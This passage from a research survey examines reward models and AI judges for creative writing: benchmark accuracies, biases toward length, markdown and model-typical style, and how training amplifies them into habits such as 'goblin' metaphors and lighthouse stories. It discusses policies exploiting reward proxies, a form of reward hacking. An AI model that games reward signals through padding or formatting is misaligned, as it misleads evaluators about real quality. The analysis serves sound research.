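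Length was the other problem. A program that always picked the longer story would have been right on 65.25% of the remaining pairs. Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length, then discarded pairs until the groups were symmetrical, so that length no longer predicted which story won. For example, if 300 winners were about 200 words longer than the losers and only 180 were about 200 words shorter, they would drop 120 of the 300.

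To test the effect of balancing, they also trained a small reward model on a much larger set of unbalanced pairs. Its accuracy on the balanced test levelled off at 70%, lower than with the balanced training data, and it strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Without the rule about posting times, accuracy stopped at 65%. A policy trained on that model's rewards would probably have learned to write longer stories, even though 70% accuracy looks respectable next to the other results.

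The best reward model trained on the balanced pairs, a scalar model that gives each text a single number, agreed with the votes 78% of the time. A generative reward model, which reads both texts and writes its verdict, did about equally well when it answered with just "A" or "B". Among ten general models with no such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, at 73%. Several other large models scored about 70%, and two small open models scored 58% and 60%.

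In preference training, however, a reward model has to rank stories written by a language model, not by Reddit users. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their reward model picked the best and the worst. When 46 crowd-workers compared the two, they chose the story the reward model had ranked best 56.4% of the time. Readers disagree with each other, so even an excellent reward model would fall well short of 100%. But 56.4% is a small advantage for the best of 64 stories over the worst, and it is more relevant to training than the 78%.

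The votes also reflect the taste of one forum. The researchers used a simple model, which predicted the winner 61.2% of the time, to see which features went with winning. Stories did better with detailed inner thoughts, witty or dark dialogue, or jokes about storytelling. They did worse with sustained first-person narration or long explanations of an invented world. A reward model that learned to mark down first-person narration would mark down a diary even when the prompt asked for one.

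### Ratings by trained readers

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark designed to test taste alone, using texts without obvious mistakes. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs from 51 kinds of writing, including poems, product manuals and eulogies. Language models wrote all the texts. After a filter had removed responses with serious errors, 11 trained raters scored the rest from 0 to 3, mainly for creativity, style and emotional effect. A pair qualified if at least two of three raters agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

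Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% on these pairs, and 14 chat models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%. But one scalar model scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, far too high to be luck, and the best judge, Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored 68.7% in English. The scalar average may be wrong. Two quite different models have identical English results in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth, so one row may be a copying mistake.

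The headline result of 81.8% accuracy for generative reward models, which reason before they choose, is one model's score in one language. The table gives the accuracy of all three models.

| Generative reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Mean | 67.0% | 62.1% |

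Across both languages, the mean is 64.6%, so the advantage over the scalar models is about 12 points, not 29. The two weaker models average 58%.

The pairs are also less closely matched for length than the paper's abstract suggests. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long preferred texts account for much of that gap, but the medians still differ, at 962 and 792 words. In Chinese the averages are 1,874 and 1,458. The published figures don't show how often the longer text won, so it is unclear how well a judge could do by always picking the longer one.

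Accuracy varied widely between genres. One scalar model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing, while Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on English scripts. Some of this variation is noise. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre has only 11 pairs and that 18.2% means two right out of 11. English scripts seem to have only about 23 pairs, but 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on them, so those errors form a pattern. The judges apparently favour a kind of script that the raters liked less, and a policy trained on one of these judges would learn to write it.

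### Rewards from experts' edits

An editor's changes show what is wrong with a text more precisely than a vote does. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained several Writing Quality Reward Models on LAMP, a collection of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had improved, with about eight edits to each. In one example, the editor cut a comparison between the rain and the narrator's heartbeat. Each paragraph has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing, so the data can teach a model both to compare two versions and to grade a single one. The best reward model learned both tasks and was based on ModernBERT-Large, a small network that processes text but doesn't generate it.

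They tested the models on five sets of pairs. The table shows the accuracy of their best model and two untrained judges, and the scores Fein and colleagues later reported for their own reward model on the same sets.

| Test set and preferred text | Best edit-trained model | o3 | GPT-4o | LitBench model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror: a famous author's text over an AI imitation | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% | 50.2% |
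| Art or Artifice: the story that experts ranked higher | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% | 47.2% |
| LAMP test: the draft or edit that experts ranked higher | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% | 47.8% |
| Style Mimic: a famous author's text over a student's imitation | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% | 66.8% |
| LM Arena: the response that online users chose | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% | 53.8% |
| Average | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% | 53.1% |

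The edit-trained model's lead comes from two of the five sets, Synthetic Mirror and LAMP. On Synthetic Mirror, a model can succeed just by recognising machine-written text, and the AI detector Pangram scores 100%. Pangram doesn't assess quality, but its average over all five sets is 65.0%, higher than any untrained judge's. The LAMP test resembles the edit-trained model's training data. On the other three sets, o3 averages 70.8% and the edit-trained model 66.3%.

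GPT-4o's score of 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror means that it almost always preferred the AI imitation to the original, and it had written half of those imitations itself. The AI judge in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) also systematically favoured machine-written stories, although human readers found them largely indistinguishable in quality from stories by people. This bias may not come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), that training makes a model's own stories more predictable but barely changes how much the model favours predictable stories as a judge.

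Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested their reward model by using it to choose among edits. For each of 100 AI drafts, a language model trained on LAMP produced 20 edited versions. Nine professional writers then ranked the original draft, a random edit and the edit with the highest reward. The highest-reward edit ranked best, averaging 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. The writers' preferences matched the reward model's scores in 66% of comparisons.

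Writers agreed with the model more often when the scores were further apart. When two versions differed by half a point or less, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. When they differed by more than three points, this rose to 80%. The scores are therefore useful for choosing between very different texts, but they cause problems in GRPO because even tiny differences in reward can produce full-size updates, and writers agree with the model on those differences only slightly more often than chance.

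A reward model's skill does not transfer well from one collection to another. The LitBench model is near chance on four of the five sets in the table. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often reward models could pick the best of four stories, and the edit-trained model was right 24.0% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. GPT-4o was the best existing model on that test, at 66.3%, and a reward model trained for the paper on about 100,000 story pairs reached 75.0%. But four language models chose most of the winning stories by vote before people checked them, and language models also labelled many of the training pairs. The 75.0% may therefore partly measure agreement with AI judges' preferences.

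### A reward model for storytelling

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a generative reward model to train a storytelling model. The reward model receives character profiles, the plot so far, an outline of what should happen next and two possible continuations. It then writes an analysis of both continuations and picks one. It is meant to reward good continuations that follow the outline, not a particular style.

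The researchers began with over 4,000 labelled pairs and asked Gemini-2.5-Pro to explain which continuation was better, once in each order. They kept the explanations only when Gemini chose the labelled winner both times, which left about 1,400 pairs, or roughly a third, compared with the quarter that random guessing would have left. They first trained their model to imitate these explanations. They then trained it with GRPO on the remaining pairs, along with other pairs on which several strong models agreed, rewarding each correct verdict. They gave confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers 1.5 times the usual weight, and confident correct answers half the usual weight.

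On 500 test pairs labelled by professional screenwriters, the largest version scored 63.1% after imitation and 68.3% after GRPO. Claude-4-Sonnet scored 62.0%, Gemini-2.5-Pro 60.0% and a scalar reward model of the same size 54.1%. With 500 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about four points. The main text attributes the training labels to professional screenwriters, but an appendix attributes them to language models, so their source is less certain.

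Li and colleagues used the reward model to train a 72-billion-parameter policy, and people compared the resulting stories on 300 new prompts. The policy beat its supervised starting point in 72.4% of comparisons and Gemini-2.5-Pro in 59.1%, with some ties in both cases. It also won 62.7% of comparisons against a policy trained the same way with the scalar reward model. This last comparison isolates the effect of the reward, and shows that a reward model that is wrong almost a third of the time can still improve a policy's writing. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of judgments, but the policy can learn to earn reward from systematic ones.

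### Does it help a judge to reason first?

*LitBench* and *Beyond Correctness* seem to contradict each other on whether reasoning helps reward models judge writing. In *LitBench*, a generative reward model that learned to explain its choice scored 72%, while the version that answered with one letter scored about 78%. In *Beyond Correctness*, the models that reasoned before choosing did best. But the studies differ in how the models learned to reason, who wrote the texts and who judged them. The table adds the two studies that trained models on edits and on story continuations.

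| Study | Training in reasoning | Texts | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LitBench* | Imitation of GPT-4.1's explanations | Stories by Reddit users | Reddit votes | 72%, against 78% without reasoning |
| *Beyond Correctness* | Reinforcement learning, in models built by others | AI writing of many kinds | Trained raters with a rubric | 64.6%, against 52.7% for scalar models |
| *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* | Imitation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations | AI drafts, edited drafts and human texts | Mostly experts' rankings or authorship | 67.3%, against 57.6% without reasoning |
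| *Rewarding Creativity* | Imitation of Gemini-2.5-Pro, then reinforcement learning | Story continuations | Screenwriters | 68.3%, against 54.1% for a scalar model |

Only *LitBench* and *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* compare generative models with and without reasoning. The scalar models in *Beyond Correctness* had different training data and often different base models from the generative ones, so reasoning is only one possible explanation for the gap between them. Among the 14 chat models in that study, reasoning ability barely correlated with accuracy (0.08). OpenAI's o3 with high reasoning effort scored 48.1% in English, below several models without explicit reasoning.

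The training method probably explains part of the disagreement. When the *LitBench* model only has to answer "A" or "B", it is trained entirely on the verdict. When it also has to reproduce GPT-4.1's explanation, the verdict is a tiny part of the text, so most of the training teaches it to sound like GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 itself agreed with the votes only 70% of the time, close to the 72% of the model that imitated it. Reasoning reduced agreement less in larger models, which reached 74%.

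*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training small language models on people's written critiques of 12,000 pairs of chatbot responses. Training two models to imitate the critiques lowered their accuracy on *LitBench* from 62.8% to 60.5% for one and from 67.0% to 63.8% for the other. Reinforcement learning on the same data, with rewards for a correct verdict and for reasons consistent with the human critique, gave 63.5% and 65.8%. It avoided most of the loss in accuracy but brought no clear improvement over the original models.

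The researchers' method adds 48,000 pairs without critiques, some of them from *LitBench*'s training data. A separate model lists the points a good critique should cover and checks whether the judge's critique covers them correctly. With this reward, the two judge models reached 65.7% and 69.6%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format and the verdict reached 63.3% and 66.7% on the same pairs, so checking the reasons helped. However, DPO, which doesn't score the critiques, reached 64.3% and 69.3%, and the second figure is almost the same as the full method's.

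A model's accuracy also depends on who wrote the texts. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, learning to write explanations raised a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 30 points on Art or Artifice and 12 on Synthetic Mirror, but by three points or less on each of the other sets. Every pair in Synthetic Mirror, and some in Art or Artifice, has one text by a human and one by a machine. The model may have learned to spot typical AI prose, because the explanations often criticised clichés and forced metaphors. That would not help on *LitBench*, where people wrote both stories. The best model in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, the small ModernBERT one, wrote no explanations.

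The labels may matter for a similar reason. The raters in *Beyond Correctness* worked from written criteria, and a model that reasons through criteria does roughly the same. Reddit readers vote for whatever they enjoyed, often a twist or a joke, which a model can easily miss when it compares imagery and structure point by point. RM-R1-14B, a larger relative of the model that scored 81.8%, reached only 65.1% on *LitBench* when Li, Wang and colleagues tested it, while UltraRM-13B, an older scalar model, reached 69.8%. No study has varied the training method, the texts and the labels one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

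Reasoning is more clearly useful for judging other kinds of answer. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a judge averaged 84.5% on a general multilingual benchmark with reasoning and 75.6% without it. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges of responses about images, found that reasoning helped more when the answer was verifiable than when the task was open-ended.

### Newer judges

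Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested more recent models on a sample of 263 pairs of texts from WritingPreferenceBench. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The last column gives the share of pairs for which the judge chose the same position both times, and so picked a different text each time.

| Judge | Accuracy | Accuracy with a rubric | Self-contradiction |
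|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 63.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 60.7% | 16.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 46.0% |

With so few pairs, differences of a few points could be chance, including the two or three points Qwen3-32B gained with reasoning turned on. A rubric helped only GPT-5.2. Newer and more capable models judged this writing no better than the best ones in the original study. The strongest models of late 2026 are not in the table and may do better.

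A developer who uses an AI judge to label training data can ask for a verdict on each pair in both orders and discard the pairs where the verdicts conflict. With some judges, this would leave a smaller but much more accurate set. A judge that contradicts itself on a pair is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its accuracy on the other pairs can be calculated from the table. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was consistent on only 100 of the 263 pairs, but by this calculation it was right on 72 of those. The method would help less with Kimi-K2.6, which was consistent on almost 90% of pairs but right on only 57% of those.

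### Good writing in the wrong style

A judge could do well on all of these benchmarks and still be poor at judging whether a text follows a requested style. Some prompts in WritingPreferenceBench do specify a style, such as a fragmented stream of consciousness in many voices. But the raters gave each text a single score that covered creativity, structure and language as well as fit to the prompt. A judge that agrees with that score may be responding to the requested style or only to the better prose.

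Style Mimic tests whether a judge prefers the work of award-winning writers to imitations by creative writing students. The judge must pick the better-written passage, and the label always favours the original author, however well the student imitated the voice. It therefore doesn't test whether a judge can recognise a match in style. The imitations in Synthetic Mirror have the same limitation.

A direct test would include pairs in which the better-written text has the wrong style. For example, the prompt could ask for a ship's log, and the judge would choose between a graceful paragraph from a tourist brochure and a plain but convincing log entry. A judge that scores general quality might well choose the brochure. Repeating the comparison with a request for a brochure, as in the reversed training pairs, would check that the judge's choice changes with the request.

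Human readers give different answers when asked about quality and about style. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) asked experts and lay readers to judge human and AI writing separately for quality and for fidelity to a style. Experts preferred the text from AI fine-tuned on books in 62.2% of their judgments on quality and 81.1% on style. A reward based on their quality judgments would therefore have reflected much less of the model's success than one based on their style judgments. Lay readers often said they chose a text because it flowed well or was easier to follow, and they praised clarity and concision. Those are reasonable criteria for most writing, but they are a bad guide to judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for his very long sentences.

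## Which surface features do judges reward by accident?

A judge or reward model can favour a text for a feature that has little to do with its quality or the requested style. The best-documented of these features are surface markers, which a program can easily count, such as length, bold text or a punctuation mark. Many judges reward longer answers and markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text. Reward models also tend to score text higher if it is typical of certain language models. Nearly all of this evidence comes from chatbot answers, and the preference for markdown seems much weaker in creative writing.

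### How a marker gets into the reward

Suppose people compare pairs of answers in which only one has bold text, and they choose that one 60% of the time. They may be choosing it only for its content, since careful writers might use bold text more often. But if a reward model learns no other feature that predicts the choices, the Bradley-Terry model fits them best when bold text adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to an answer's reward.

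Optimisation then enlarges this small bonus. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of using bold text by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58, all else being equal. A model that used bold text in 20% of its answers would then use it in 94%, although only half the answers in the data contained bold text.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to give a reward model a significant formatting bias. Two methods then exploited that bias: best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of several answers, and a version of DPO that collects new preference pairs during training. They could do so because a model can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its answers. The study also found that human evaluators strongly preferred lists, links, bold text and emojis, so human labels would not necessarily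 solve the problem.

### Length

Researchers noticed early that models write longer answers after preference training, but mostly treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. The preferences in their three datasets were about general helpfulness, not requested styles.

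The researchers grouped answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. If training had only made the answers longer, answers of the same length would have earned the same reward as before. They also trained models with a reward that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|.

If the target is 156 tokens, a 156-token answer gets a reward of 1 and a 78-token answer gets 0.5. AI judges then compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before PPO.

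| | General questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On general questions, almost all the gain in reward came from writing more. Length mattered less for the technical answers, probably because they were already close to the length limit. The learned reward models did no better than the length formula, apart from a two-point difference on general questions.

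The AI judges' preference for longer answers does not fully explain these win rates. When Singhal and colleagues had the original model answer each general question eight times and kept the longest answer, the kept answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained on the length formula won 56% with answers averaging 118 tokens, so the training must have changed more than length. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and so pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

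Length bias has persisted since PPO. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found that a standard reward model's scores had a 0.53 correlation with length, even though its training data did not explicitly favor length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified version of GRPO improved the answers at least as much while keeping the average at 1,178 tokens.

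Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against wordy answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a correct and an incorrect answer to school maths problems. The correct answer was either concise or a wordy rewrite, nearly three times as long on average. An older model, based on the DeBERTa network, chose the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was wordy. Four newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose the correct answer less often when it was wordy. For one of them, the rate fell from 81.2% to 56.2%.

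Even the newer models don't penalise length on every kind of text. When they scored 64 answers to the same chat prompt, three of the four gave slightly higher scores to longer answers, with average correlations between 0.07 and 0.13, and the fourth gave slightly higher scores to shorter ones. A developer can't assume a reward model's length bias on one kind of text will hold for another.

### Markdown

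In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested whether judges prefer markdown when the content stays the same. A language model answered 50 questions, writing each answer once in markdown and once in plain prose. Five AI judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The markdown score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no overall preference. If there are no ties, a score of +0.76 means the judge chose markdown 88% of the time.

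Soumik measured length bias in the same way, using 50 pairs in which the longer answer added elaboration but no new facts. The last column shows how often each judge chose markdown in a subset of 30 pairs that people also judged.

| Judge | Markdown score | Markdown score, creative writing only | Length score | Chose markdown, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.25 | +0.40 | 97% |
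| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.40 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 0.00 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.45 | −0.04 | 53% |

Markdown mattered more than length for every judge except Llama. The judges could still recognise when a longer answer was better. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, they chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

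Headings and lists can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for markdown is not necessarily a mistake. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each chose which version they would rather read and use in the 30 pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the judges. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so neither version was clearly more readable. The study was tiny, and one of the two annotators had designed it. With a margin of error of about 13 points, the human figure could be as high as 70%, which is close to Llama's 73% but far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%.

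When both answers were identical, position bias was negligible by comparison, and no judge favoured the first or second position by more than 0.04 on the same scale. However, a judge can easily call two identical texts a tie, and order mattered more when the answers differed. On 400 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro declared a tie 3% of the time, but this rose to 14% when Soumik showed it each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. These judges date from mid-2025 or earlier, and some of the newer judges that Chen and colleagues tested on creative texts gave conflicting verdicts far more often.

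### The style of particular language models

A reward model may also favour a way of writing that no single marker captures. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher scores to responses that are typical of a particular language model. For each response, they calculated

typicality for model m = log-probability per byte under m − median log-probability per byte under nine other models.

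If model m assigns a response a log-probability of −0.50 per byte and the median across the other models is −0.60, the response's typicality for m is +0.10. Subtracting the median reduces the effect of general predictability, since very predictable text is likely under every model.

The researchers then correlated typicality with reward for 4,800 responses to real chat prompts. Across ten language models, the average size of the correlation was only about 0.1 for each reward model, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in the reward rankings. Some correlations were much larger. All five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, and the highest corresponds to about 14% of the variation. The DeBERTa-based model tended to give lower rewards to text typical of Gemma-2-9B, with a correlation of −0.23.

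Reward models don't simply favour text typical of the language model they were built from. The one with the correlation of 0.37 was built from Qwen3-0.6B, yet its scores had a correlation of −0.05 with text typical of that model. Some of the correlations may reflect quality, because good answers may be relatively more probable under a capable model. That would fit the results for the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose correlations were zero or negative with all five reward models. But to the extent that the preference is for style, it would pull a policy towards the usual chatbot voice when the prompt asks for a different one.

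### What preference training changes inside a model

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, looked for these preferences in a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as dashes or legal terms. They left two Gemma-2 models unchanged and trained a small adapter for each that strengthens or weakens the features at one layer. They trained the adapters on preference pairs for general chat quality, using SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model.

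A language model sorted the features into groups, and the researchers cancelled the adapter's changes to one group at a time. In the 2-billion-parameter model, cancelling the changes to "style" features raised the preference loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while cancelling those to "alignment" features, such as features related to honesty or ethics, raised it only to 2.63. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 for style and 2.67 for alignment. Per feature, style had about 37 times as large an effect as alignment in the smaller model and about five times as large an effect in the larger one. Even if sorting errors exaggerated the difference as much as possible, the ratios would still be about 22 and 3.

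Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the training uses stylistic presentation as a proxy for quality. Their results show that formatting is a strong signal in these preference pairs, but "style" here mainly means formatting. The sorting instructions list punctuation, capital letters, code layout, headings and length, with formal or informal tone as only one item among many. The comparison with honesty and ethics also leaves out accuracy and relevance, which probably matter more in most chat answers. In the larger model, about 55% of the improvement in loss remained when the researchers cancelled the changes to both the style group and the honesty and ethics group.

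The adapters also made the models write very badly, often without spaces between words. The larger model's win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. A new adapter that could not change the formatting features reached 5.6%, so those features caused some of the damage. But full SimPO training can produce coherent models, so the adapters may rely on formatting far more than ordinary preference training does. The study is better evidence of what an optimiser can exploit in the preference pairs than of what a normally trained model learns from them.

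### When layout is the goal

Formatting can also be a deliberate training target. In *Textual Aesthetics in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models to write answers that were clear, well organised and pleasant to look at. GPT-4o revised the preferred responses in an existing dataset to improve layout and readability while keeping their meaning. Some revisions were wordy, so the researchers removed those with unusually large changes in length, which left 50,390 prompts.

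Each prompt then had a revised response (t), the original winner (w) and the original loser (l). Training made this order more probable, where r is the log-ratio reward from DPO:

P(t over w over l) = [e^r(t) / (e^r(t) + e^r(w) + e^r(l))] · [e^r(w) / (e^r(w) + e^r(l))].

If the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, the probability is 0.51 × 0.62, or 0.32. The first factor favours the revised layout, and the second preserves the original preference for a more helpful answer. The researchers gave the two parts adjustable weights in the loss.

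GPT-4o judged the results as text and as images of the formatted page. Training raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a GPT-4 baseline from 33.4% to 50.9% on text and from 47.9% to 71.9% on images. Three people agreed with the text judge 69% of the time, with the image judge 65% of the time, and with each other about 79% of the time. The model learned one general idea of good layout but did not learn to switch layouts on request. Training also lowered its win rate on a benchmark of difficult questions from 37.1% to 33.9%.

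One of the study's control experiments shows how the same layout can mislead a judge of general quality. Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train a weaker version of the 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of original winners and GPT-4o's revisions of them, which were supposed to differ only in presentation. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, rose from 5.2% to 15.8%, while its score on a knowledge test fell from 64.1 to 50.4. GPT-4o may have improved the wording as well as the layout, but the trained model clearly hadn't gained knowledge.

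Whether a surface feature is a fault depends on the request. Short sentences suit a ship's log. Headings and numbered steps help a reader follow a recipe but would spoil most ghost stories.

### From chat answers to fiction and poems

The markdown results probably apply less strongly to fiction and poetry, where headings and lists are rarely useful. In Soumik's test, the five judges' markdown scores averaged only +0.06 on creative writing, compared with +0.71 on maths. The individual creative writing scores are unreliable because the test had only ten creative questions, but every judge's markdown score was lowest in that category.

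Length bias is more likely to carry over to fiction, since the longer story usually won in the *LitBench* data before balancing. Fixed poetic forms leave less room for this bias, because adding lines to a sonnet breaks the form. None of these studies tested length bias in free verse.

Judges may also reward surface features of fiction that studies of chat would miss. The judge in *POLARIS* rewarded dense metaphors and ornate phrases, which are harder to count than bold text but can affect the reward in the same way. The tests for the style of particular language models used general chat prompts and did not report results for creative requests separately, so it is unknown whether reward models favour those styles as strongly in stories or poems.

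## Why do trained models repeat the same words and stories?

Language models repeat themselves partly because training can turn a small preference into a strong habit. In the best-documented case, a reward for a playful style also favoured the word "goblin", which then spread to responses where nobody had asked for playfulness. The causes of other repetitions, such as the thousands of stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, are less certain. Researchers call the general problem mode collapse, in which a model produces a few typical outputs and rarely produces many others that would be just as good. Giving more weight to preferred responses that are unusual during preference training makes the outputs more varied, but usually lowers measured quality slightly.

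### A reward for playfulness that favoured goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces how the models behind ChatGPT came to mention goblins and other creatures more often over several versions. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so the company checked for verbal tics. It found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when creatures began appearing in metaphors much more often.

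ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option was "Nerdy". Its instructions described an enthusiastic mentor who uses playful language to undercut pretension. OpenAI had used a dedicated reward to train the model to follow this requested style. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

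To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI did not publish the size of the difference, but even a small difference can be enough to teach a habit if it is consistent. Creature words had become a proxy for playfulness. Goblin metaphors often are playful, so the reward may have scored many individual responses correctly and still taught the model to overuse one kind of joke.

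The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy style, but the habit spread to other responses. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. For example, if the rate tripled in Nerdy responses, it also roughly tripled in ordinary ones, though from a much lower starting point. This is unsurprising because the same weights produce the responses to every prompt. An update that makes "goblin" more probable under one prompt can make it more probable under others, and a reward that never scores ordinary responses can't correct the increase there.

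OpenAI measured all of these rates and found many creature words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, but it only inferred that the Nerdy reward caused the wider habit. It did not report training an otherwise identical model without that reward, so some other part of the training could have raised the rate under both prompts. OpenAI also infers a feedback loop, in which high-reward outputs become examples for later fine-tuning and the next model starts out with the habit. The loop is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report how much it contributed.

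OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered training data that contained them. The filter had to cover more than goblins because the investigation had found the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog", however, were legitimate.

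These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions. Withdrawing a style from the product doesn't remove what a model has learned from it, though the figures don't show whether GPT-5.5 learned to mention the creatures from the reward, the fine-tuning data or both.

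### Elias in the lighthouse

Repetition is even more obvious in fiction. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models five prompts such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: three names, seven professions and "lighthouse". More than half contained "lighthouse" and 26.5% contained "Elias". 56% of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

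The obvious explanation is that the models had read many stories like these. To test this, the researchers counted how often the words appeared in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and in OLMo 3's public training data. The table gives occurrences per million words. Post-training here means all training after the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It includes fine-tuning on examples, preference training and reinforcement learning.

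| Word | The models' stories | Novels | Fiction from the web | Stories in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels, but still far rarer than in the models' own stories. Just under 4% of the post-training stories (3,053 of 78,958) contain any of the 11 words. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would use them about that often, but the models use them in almost nine out of ten stories. Hamilton and Mimno therefore conclude that frequency can't explain the pattern and that a small amount of data must have had a disproportionate influence.

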